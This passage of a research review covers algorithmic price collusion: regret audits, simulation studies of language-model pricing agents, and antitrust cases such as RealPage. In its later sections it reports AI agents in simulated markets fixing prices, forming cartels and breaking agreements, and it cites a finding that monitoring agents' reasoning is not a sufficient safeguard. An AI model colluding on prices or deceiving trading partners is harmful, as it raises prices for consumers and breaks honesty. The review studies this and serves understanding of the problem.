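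*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, studies sellers whose programs differ in speed. Lee summarizes the result as prices rising for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. The linear market from the beginning of this report, with a competitive price of 4 and a profit of 18 per firm, shows why. Suppose firm A changes its price weekly and firm B hourly. Firm B always charges the price that maximizes its profit given A's price, which in this market is 3 plus a quarter of A's price. Firm A knows that if it raises its price by 1, B will raise its own by 0.25, so A will lose fewer customers than if B's price stayed the same. A therefore charges 4.21 and B charges 4.05. A's profit rises to 18.08 and that of B, the faster firm, to 18.65, although B never punishes A.

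Arunachaleswaran and colleagues obtain much higher prices. In their model, two sellers offer an identical good that costs nothing to produce. Buyers purchase a fixed total amount at any price up to 1, from whichever seller is cheaper, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The first seller installs a no-regret algorithm. A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, with the rival's prices left as they were. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per period shrinks toward zero whatever the rival does.

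The second seller draws its price at random from a fixed distribution and ignores the first seller, so it cannot threaten anyone. The argument that prices must rise has three steps.

1. Suppose the second seller picks every price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The first seller could charge 0.5, be cheaper half the time, and earn 0.25 per period. A price below 0.25 could never earn that much, so a no-regret algorithm learns to avoid such prices.
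2. The second seller then profits whenever it happens to draw a lower price than the first seller's. If the first charges 0.5, the second earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.
3. The first seller shares the gain under any strategy the second might use. If the second earns c per period on average, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of periods. By always charging c/2, the first seller could have earned at least c²/8, and its no-regret guarantee means that it earns about that much or more.

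The second seller can do better with a more carefully chosen distribution. Suppose the chance that its price exceeds p is 1/(e·p), where e ≈ 2.718, for every p between 1/e and just below 1. Any price in that range earns the first seller the same amount, 1/e or about 0.37. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the highest price slightly more profitable for the first seller than the rest, so it learns to charge almost 1. The second seller usually charges less and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay about 2/e, or 0.74, which matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated numerically for up to 200 price levels.

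If the first seller's algorithm also satisfies a stricter no-regret condition, each firm's program is almost the best possible response to the other's, among all algorithms. Neither firm then has a reason to replace its program, so the outcome is not a failure to optimize. Still, the model has only two sellers, and it favors high prices by assuming that buyers never purchase less as the price rises toward 1. The result also depends on the two firms using different kinds of program. When both use the stricter type of no-regret algorithm, or both use one of several common simpler types, prices become competitive.

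### Auditing prices for regret

Because programs from the stricter class compete when they face each other, Hartline and colleagues propose requiring every seller to show that its program behaves like one. Their measure is calibrated regret. It asks how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it charged with another one, for instance by charging 9 whenever it had charged 10. In symbols,

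R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

where p_t is the price in period t, u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period given the rivals' actual prices, T is the number of periods, and σ is the replacement rule. With the profits from Harrington's table, a firm that always charges the high price against a high-priced rival earns 4 and could have earned 6, so R = 2. If both firms price low, R = 0. Regret is therefore high whether a firm refrains from undercutting because it expects retaliation or because its program has overlooked the opportunity.

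Ordinary regret considers only a single replacement price, so it misses some of these cases. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller recognizes buyers who place little value on both products and charges them 0.30, while charging everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned the seller more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, so calibrated regret detects the high price.

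The auditor needs each price charged, the sales at that price, and the probabilities with which the program chose among its prices, but not the program's code. The main difficulty is estimating sales at prices the seller did not charge in a given period. If a program randomly charges 5 in one period out of 20, the auditor multiplies the sales in those periods by 20 and counts the other periods as zero, which gives the right average for a price of 5. The auditor then calculates the gain from every possible replacement, adds a margin for error, and passes the seller if the total is low enough.

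The original test required a program to charge every allowed price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. For a price that the program never charges, their auditor assumes the same sales as at the next lower price that it does charge. Demand at the higher price cannot exceed that, so the estimate errs against the seller. The test still needs a lot of data. Their formula guarantees a correct result only after about 6.8 billion pricing decisions if there are ten prices, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, with a tolerated regret of 5 percent of the maximum price and 95 percent confidence. This is a worst-case bound, but they accept that the test suits mainly online markets with very frequent sales.

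A more serious weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. The auditor therefore assumes whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret lowest. In the linear market, a firm with a cost of 1 that charges the monopoly price of 5.50 would pass if the auditor thought a cost of 3.25 plausible, because 5.50 is the competitive price at that cost. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning programs. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, so it would have passed with a threshold of 0.006. They suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the industry, and note that regulators could require pricing software to record the costs users enter.

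Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example shows that auditing one seller is not enough, because the first seller passes while prices stay high. Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail the audit. It earns 0.37 while its rival charges almost 1, and it would have earned almost 1 by always charging a fixed price slightly below its rival's. When costs are known, two sellers cannot both have negligible calibrated regret and keep prices above the competitive level.

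The second seller could fairly object that its rival would have lowered its own price in response. Calibrated regret ignores such responses by design, so the rule effectively requires firms to set prices without considering how competitors will react. Breyer thought a court could hardly order people to do that. But programmers can comply, because algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret already exist.

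### Detection, blame and remedy

Forcing a price cut tests whether programs retaliate. Asker and colleagues' programs cannot retaliate, so they would pass this test even though they charged about four times the competitive price. A regret audit would catch them, but it would also fail a program that is bad at choosing prices and has no effect on its rivals. Failing the audit is therefore better evidence that a program needs replacing than that its owner intended to collude.

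Blame is harder to assign when nobody designed a threat. A firm whose program is stuck at a high price can truthfully say that the program is failing to maximize the firm's profit. But the firm still benefits from the high price. At a price of 8.34, each firm in Asker and colleagues' study earned about 3.2 per period, compared with less than 0.07 at the competitive price. A firm that keeps using software it knows tends to produce such results is easier to blame than one that doesn't know.

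The remedies can conflict. If programs overlook profitable price cuts, giving them more information about rivals' prices and demand should make them more competitive. Banchio and Mantegazza recommend that designers of online markets provide enough feedback to achieve this. If programs are punishing each other, the same information helps them detect undercutting, although Calzolari and colleagues found that withholding it reduced profits only slightly. A regulator would need to know which problem it faces before deciding what data sellers may share.

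## Do pricing agents built on language models collude?

A language-model pricing agent is a large language model that sets a firm's prices using the market data and instructions it is given. In simulated markets, two such agents often reach prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs typically needed hundreds of thousands. The size of the increase depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and the data it receives. Economists call this collusion only if the agents sustain the high prices by punishing undercutting, and it is less clear that they do.

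### How an agent chooses a price

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced a design that several later experiments adapt. Each period has four steps.

1. The agent receives a text that states its goal, which is to maximize the user's profit in the long run. The text also gives the cost per unit and a price above which no customer would buy.
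2. The same text lists the last 100 periods, with the agent's own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices.
3. Below that are two notes, one of plans and one of insights, which the model wrote in the previous period. The model has no other memory between periods.
4. The model writes down its observations, rewrites both notes and names a price.

The instructions do not give the demand formula, mention that the rival is a computer, or suggest cooperating or retaliating. The agents cannot send each other messages.

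Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model starts with a good deal of knowledge about markets from its training text. When Fish and colleagues asked agents that had seen no market data whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the agents answered yes every time. Asker and colleagues' Q-learning programs came close to the competitive price once they could use similar knowledge. Language-model agents already have this knowledge, so a lack of it cannot explain high prices among them.

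In a market without a rival, GPT-4 earned at least 99 percent of the maximum profit in nearly every period after the first 100. None of the four other models tested in late 2023 and early 2024 settled on the monopoly price, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the notes but in only 6 of 12 without them.

### Two GPT-4 sellers and a change of wording

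The main experiment uses Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, where the competitive benchmark is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Fish and colleagues ran it 42 times for 300 periods each, equivalent to less than two weeks of hourly price changes. In every run, they told the agents to explore different strategies for the sake of long-run profit. In half of the runs, they added that the agents "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other half, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

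Prices ended above the competitive benchmark with both wordings. With the second, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and the profit gain Δ was about 55 percent. With the first, prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Neither wording appears to invite collusion, so a merchant could choose the more harmful one in good faith. Asking the model would not help much either, since ChatGPT assured the researchers that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

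If the two firms use different wordings, the agent with the first wording charges more and earns less than its rival. A firm using the wording that leads to the highest prices therefore risks losing profit to a rival that does not use it.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the first wording and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price was 1.79 and Δ was about 43 percent. The result was well below GPT-4's with the same wording, but still far from competitive.

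### Does fear of a price war keep prices high?

The agents' notes suggest that one reason they set high prices was to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the first wording, who also set the higher prices.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound each run to an early period. They replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average than the original ones. When they inserted a plan to undercut the rival instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the insights in both cases, so the opposite results indicate that the content of the plan affected the prices.

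The effect is small, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It comes from one sentence planted at one moment, so the agents' general disposition may matter more. Fear of a price war is one cause of the high prices, but the experiment does not show that it is the main one.

There is less evidence that the agents would start a price war. When a rival's last price had been 0.10 lower, an agent's price was on average about 0.01 lower with the first wording and 0.002 lower with the second. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods. But the response is much milder than that of Calvano and colleagues' programs, which more than matched a rival's price cut. It also may not be punishment, since a seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does.

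In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) conclude that monitoring pricing agents' written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

Competing firms may give their agents different goals and data. Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when agents differ in these ways, using the same two-firm market and an openly available DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They wrote a discount factor into each agent's instructions, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. In another test, both agents were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. They then repeated these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each pairing five times. The table shows average prices.

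| Pair of agents | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one without the rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 1.05 |

Two patient agents built on DeepSeek priced 22 percent above the competitive benchmark. Making one agent impatient reduced this gap to 10 percent, and withholding the rival's prices from one agent reduced it to 7 percent.

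Theory gives a reason why data should matter. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, then a firm keeps its price up when

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / [(π_D − π_C) + ρ(π_C − π_N)].

With Harrington's profits, the threshold is 1/2 when the rival always notices, 2/3 when it notices half the time, and 4/5 when it notices a quarter of the time. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without data held its price at about 1.60. The other agent tried charging more, got no response, and settled at 1.55.

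The paper's title calls collusion between AI agents fragile, but the GPT-5-mini results only partly support this. Both kinds of mismatch lowered prices, yet the mismatched pairs still charged more than the monopoly price of 1.93. Two impatient GPT-5-mini agents priced barely above cost, even though each could have earned more by raising its price. The model seems to exaggerate whatever its instructions emphasize.

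Pairing a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program was a more drastic mismatch. Prices never settled, ending at 1.51 if the program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues think the program could not interpret the agent's attempts to cooperate. But they had trained it against another Q-learning program, and Calvano and colleagues found that such programs do much worse with any unfamiliar partner. A difference in size between two language models had little effect on the final price. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model took more than twice as long to settle but still reached 1.78.

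### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They compared all the prices with the two-seller benchmark of 1.47, although the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table instead uses benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the distance |
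|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Adding a third seller did not help buyers. Prices fell with a fourth and fifth, and the five agents did not settle on stable prices within 1,000 periods. But their lowest price at the end was still about 15 percent above the competitive level for five sellers, not 3 percent as the paper's comparison implies.

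### Markets of unlike models

Lee asked what happens when rival firms buy their agents from different AI companies. He used the cheapest model from each of four providers (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek), with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. In each run, four firms competed for 200 periods, and each mix of models had 20 runs. He based the instructions on Fish and colleagues' first wording, but showed the agents only the last 20 periods. The table shows eight of the eleven mixes. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

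| Agents in the market | Profit gain Δ | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
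| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. The firms earned less than under competition, which is why Δ is negative, and buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all four agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

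Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Averaged over all mixed markets, Δ was 0.31, compared with 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Both lowered their prices over about 30 periods and then mostly held them, so markets with Gemini tended to stay at a higher price. Two GPT agents were enough to keep most markets from settling. The evidence for any single mix is weak. After Lee corrected for testing seven mixes, only the market with one agent of each kind still differed from its single-model counterparts, and only on one of his two tests.

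The agents that kept prices high did not earn the most profit. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. By charging six cents less, the DeepSeek firms earned a Δ of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms. When a rival undercut them after the first 30 periods, Gemini agents lowered their own prices in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 percent.

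The two models with the highest profits in their own markets rarely punished undercutting, and DeepSeek could undercut Gemini for the rest of the run without losing its advantage. This makes it hard to call the outcome collusion in Harrington's sense. The agents may expect retaliation that would mostly never come, in which case prices stay high as long as no agent tests that expectation. But fear of a price war can hardly be the whole explanation, because although Gemini agents mentioned price wars in about a quarter of their notes, Claude agents did so in only 4 percent.

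### What the agent is shown

Bichler and colleagues compared two ways for a firm to use the same model, mainly Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, which follows Fish and colleagues' design, the agent sees the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and sets one price per period. In the second, the agent sees a summary of its own sales and profits at each price, but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and the program uses those probabilities to draw prices until the next decision. The second version costs less to run because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

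In tests on a market for identical goods, where the competitive price is close to cost, buyers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade when both firms used the first version and 95 percent when both used the second.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with slightly different products and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, cut the price increase roughly in half. Doing both lowered it further. Language-model agents thus seem to depend much more on seeing rivals' prices than the Q-learning programs in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* depended on seeing rivals' output.

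Hiding prices is not a reliable remedy, however. In one run with identical goods, a full-record agent faced an agent that received summaries and set new probabilities every period. When both could see rival prices, the first agent charged the highest possible price, 0.36, throughout the last 100 periods. The second matched it two thirds of the time, charged slightly less in the other periods, and earned 66 percent of the profit. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, the average price was 0.26, still more than double the top of the competitive range. The second agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

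Firms may also buy these agents for reasons unrelated to high prices. Agents using summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of industry profit against four conventional learning algorithms over 2,000 periods by undercutting algorithms that were still experimenting. But if enough firms adopt agents for this advantage, the agents will increasingly face each other.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ on how much adding sellers lowers prices. Keppo and colleagues saw prices fall markedly with four DeepSeek agents, while four Claude agents in Lee's market kept prices close to the monopoly level. The choice of model probably explains much of this difference, since Lee's four DeepSeek agents also ended with fairly low prices. Bichler and colleagues found that a group of four full-record agents held the highest possible price and a group of three priced lower, but each result comes from a single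 run.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether variety among agents protects buyers. Keppo and colleagues recommend encouraging it, based on evidence from agents with different goals, data or learning methods. Lee gave every agent the same goal and data and varied only the model. A different model may keep prices high just as readily, but an agent that ignores the future has no incentive to, and one that cannot see its rival's prices has difficulty coordinating.

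Findings on patience also appear to conflict. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, the average price barely changed. But that instruction expressed only a preference, and theory predicts a large effect only when agents are told to disregard later profit altogether, as with a discount factor of 0.

Results for OpenAI's models are the hardest to reconcile. GPT-5.2 settled between the competitive and monopoly prices, patient GPT-5 mini agents priced above the monopoly level, and the GPT-5 nano agents in Lee's study never settled on a price. The experiments differed in model size, amount of reasoning, instructions and number of firms, so we cannot tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

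### Dividing markets and agreeing on prices

Firms can also avoid competing by leaving some products to each other. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms, run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents, chose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the good that its rival made more cheaply. Some specialization like this saves costs and would happen under competition too, but complete withdrawal leaves each good with a single seller, which can charge a monopoly price. *Institutional AI* (2026) revisits this market with newer models, and Lee notes that pairs from different providers divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

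In all these experiments, agents could communicate only through their prices or output. Agents can email each other in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to finish with the most money. The agents can also trade and transfer money.

Several models used this freedom to fix prices. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organized what it called a price cartel in a round against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model agreed with one rival on a price for bottled water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*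 found that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when competing against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

The models sometimes broke these agreements. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Some trade reports wrongly name Claude Opus 5 as the winner, citing its average balance of $11,182 from a separate test without competitors.

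One would expect agents to break their promises when nothing enforces them and undercutting is profitable. The reports give no competitive benchmark, so they cannot show how much the simulated customers overpaid. They do show agents proposing and making explicit agreements, which would be a cartel if human managers did the same. Fish and colleagues blocked every channel except prices, so they think their results may understate the problem in real markets, where agents could have other ways to communicate.

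## Have pricing algorithms raised real prices, and when is that illegal?

Prices have risen in some real markets after sellers adopted pricing software. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, online merchants and American apartment buildings. Researchers can rarely inspect the software, so they have to work out from prices whether sellers stopped competing or just became better at predicting demand. American courts, however, mainly ask whether the sellers agreed to anything.

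### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. Apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers, and stations can use the same data to watch each other's prices. Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

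No public record shows which stations bought the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain in an article of the same name how they inferred it. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

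Stations that adopted the software may have differed from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as better management. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brand headquarters probably helped pay for the software, and a brand's decision should not depend on conditions at any one station.

On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them adopted, by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. If the software had only improved forecasts of demand, local monopolists should have gained too.

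The working version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reports that in markets with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre (€1.60 on a 50-litre tank) when both adopted pricing programs. The increase began only about a year later, which the researchers take as a sign that the programs were learning to collude tacitly. But Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs would have needed far more than a year. According to Clark and Ershov, commercial programs first train on past data, which gives them a head start.

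Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. These immediate cuts remove the gain from undercutting, as a punishment would. A competitive seller might react the same way, so the rise in margins is stronger evidence of collusion.

The main weakness is that the researchers never observed adoption. The 2021 version identified adopters by three habits instead of four, and found that 30 percent of stations had adopted and that margins rose by 9 percent. The average effect therefore depends on how researchers identify adopters, though the effect of adoption by every station barely changed, from 38 to almost 40 percent. The researchers also could not tell whether neighboring stations used the same software, which may matter legally.

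### Merchants on Amazon

Repricing tools, which automatically change a merchant's prices in response to competitors, at first lowered online prices. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that Amazon merchants who started using a tool cut their own prices by about 17 percent, and that market prices fell by about 10 percent.

The companies that sell the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs, and competitors often did. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a merchant adopted such a strategy. Prices in a market that went through both changes would end up roughly where they started, although the two estimates come from different groups of products.

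The resulting prices move in cycles, much like those of Klein's Q-learning programs. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, so prices could rise much further if resetting spread, though it was still fairly rare in his data. Writing for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, Fisher (2025) argues that when real pricing algorithms lower prices, the effect is short-lived. Musolff's results show how that can happen, but not that it usually does.

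### Rent-setting software

The largest dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data by hand on landlords' decisions to adopt pricing software and matched them with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They examined whether the software helps each landlord respond faster to the market or recommends rents that maximize the users' combined profit.

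| Comparison | If landlords only respond faster | If users price jointly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies | Lower rents, fewer vacancies |
| Users and non-users in a recovery | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
| Users, as more neighbors adopt the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise, occupancy falls | Rents rose, occupancy fell |

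The 2008–2010 recession provides clear evidence of faster responses, which helped renters at the time. The last row suggests joint pricing, but rising costs in the same neighborhoods could produce the same pattern.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters in ten cities switch between buildings. From this they calculated the markup each landlord would charge to maximize its own profit, and the markup it would charge to maximize joint profit with other users of pricing software. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's cost. The estimate based on the correct explanation of pricing should be unrelated to things that affect only markups. The results favored joint pricing among users of the same program, but they found no significant evidence of it between users of two rival programs. After RealPage, which owned one of the programs, bought the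 other in 2017, the test for coordination among all users was inconclusive.

They estimate the extra markup at $25 per apartment per month in 2019. About 4.2 million apartments used the software, so the total would be about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives about $1.5 billion. They do not claim to have found an agreement. They had no access to the algorithms and cannot explain how the joint pricing came about.

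The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated a larger effect, with coordination costing renters in affected buildings about $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains the method. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses 4.79 percent of its demand, mostly to other buildings. If all buildings do so, they lose only 1.93 percent. The economists set the loss for software users between these two figures, based on the software's share of the local market. If a quarter of apartments use it, the loss would be about 4.1 percent, and the standard formula for a profit-maximizing markup then gives a rent about 5 percent higher than without coordination.

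This calculation assumes that users price as one firm, so it estimates how much coordination would cost without testing whether it occurred. The economists also acknowledge as a limitation that they held renters' sensitivity to price fixed as rents rose.

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in a PYMNTS article that the true effect may be small. When nearly all apartments are full, a landlord has little room for renters who leave a more expensive landlord nearby. Landlords therefore already compete less, so they gain less by coordinating. An empty apartment is also weak evidence of collusion, because a landlord may be holding it for a renter who will pay more next month.

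Pooled data can also change rents without collusion, by telling landlords more about demand. A preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, develops a method for finding rents that are too high for better information to explain and would have to be sustained by punishment. Harrington (2024) looks instead at how firms came to adopt the software. In his model, the adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if they coordinated their adoption, but not if each decided independently.

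### People who agree and use software to carry it out

Cases are easiest for a court when people make the agreement. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon. He and other sellers had agreed on prices for certain posters and used pricing algorithms to keep to them, and Topkins had written code to do this. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. A year later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, another online poster seller, £163,371. Trod and a rival, GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, and both had set their repricing software accordingly.

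The software made no legal difference in either case, because the sellers had formed a cartel and prosecutors could charge them without a new legal theory.

### RealPage and its customers

Rivals that buy pricing software from the same supplier can coordinate through it without ever speaking to each other. Lawyers call coordination through a common third party a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Here the supplier is the hub and its contracts with customers are the spokes. A contract with a supplier is ordinary business, so plaintiffs who want the court to treat the whole arrangement as price fixing must also show that the customers agreed among themselves, at least tacitly.

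The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected confidential data from landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. Built-in rules called guardrails overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

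Under Section 1, the government alleged agreements to share confidential information and agreements to use software that aligned rents. Neither claim requires proof that landlords promised each other to charge a particular rent. The government also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for rent-setting software. A 2022 ProPublica investigation prompted the first lawsuits. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

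RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. Newsday reported that the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reported in 2026 that a judge had approved the deal. These are the deal's main terms.

| Subject | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents | Use only a landlord's own data and public data, with two narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use competitors' confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease |
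| Local detail | Train existing models on areas no smaller than a state, and future models using confidential data only at national level |
| Software features | Let landlords reject any recommendation and set their own rules for accepting one automatically; treat increases and decreases alike in any price limits |
| Surveys and meetings | Stop surveying competitors for confidential data, and stop discussing pricing strategies with landlords |
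| Oversight | Accept a monitor for three years, which the government can extend by 18 months |

If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, one exception allows the use of data from a building in another metropolitan area. The other allows limited use of survey data from before September 30, 2024.

The settlement treats current confidential data as the source of the harm. That may be right, but landlords can still take recommendations from a common set of models. If public and year-old data are enough for those models to recommend rents that maximize the landlords' joint profits, the settlement may change little. Researchers could help find out by repeating Calder-Wang and Kim's test on rents set under the new rules.

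Renters also sued, and a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is roughly three months of the extra markup that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for all users, although the settlements and the estimate probably do not cover the same apartments.

The Tennessee court had earlier chosen the rule of reason over the per se rule, which made the renters' case harder. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons: the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, did not always follow the recommendations and had no way to enforce them, and the technology was new. But a federal judge in Seattle applied the per se rule to similar claims against Yardi, another supplier of rent-setting software.

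Other cases against RealPage continue. States told a federal court that the company's deal with the Justice Department does not end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in the District of Columbia's lawsuit has withdrawn the March 2027 jury trial date.

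### Two appeals courts and the same hotel software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued casino-hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. The Las Vegas plaintiffs argued that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software's recommendations, and that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, raised room prices. The trial court dismissed both claims, and the plaintiffs appealed only the second, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision, Settlement and New Legislation Part 2* explains.

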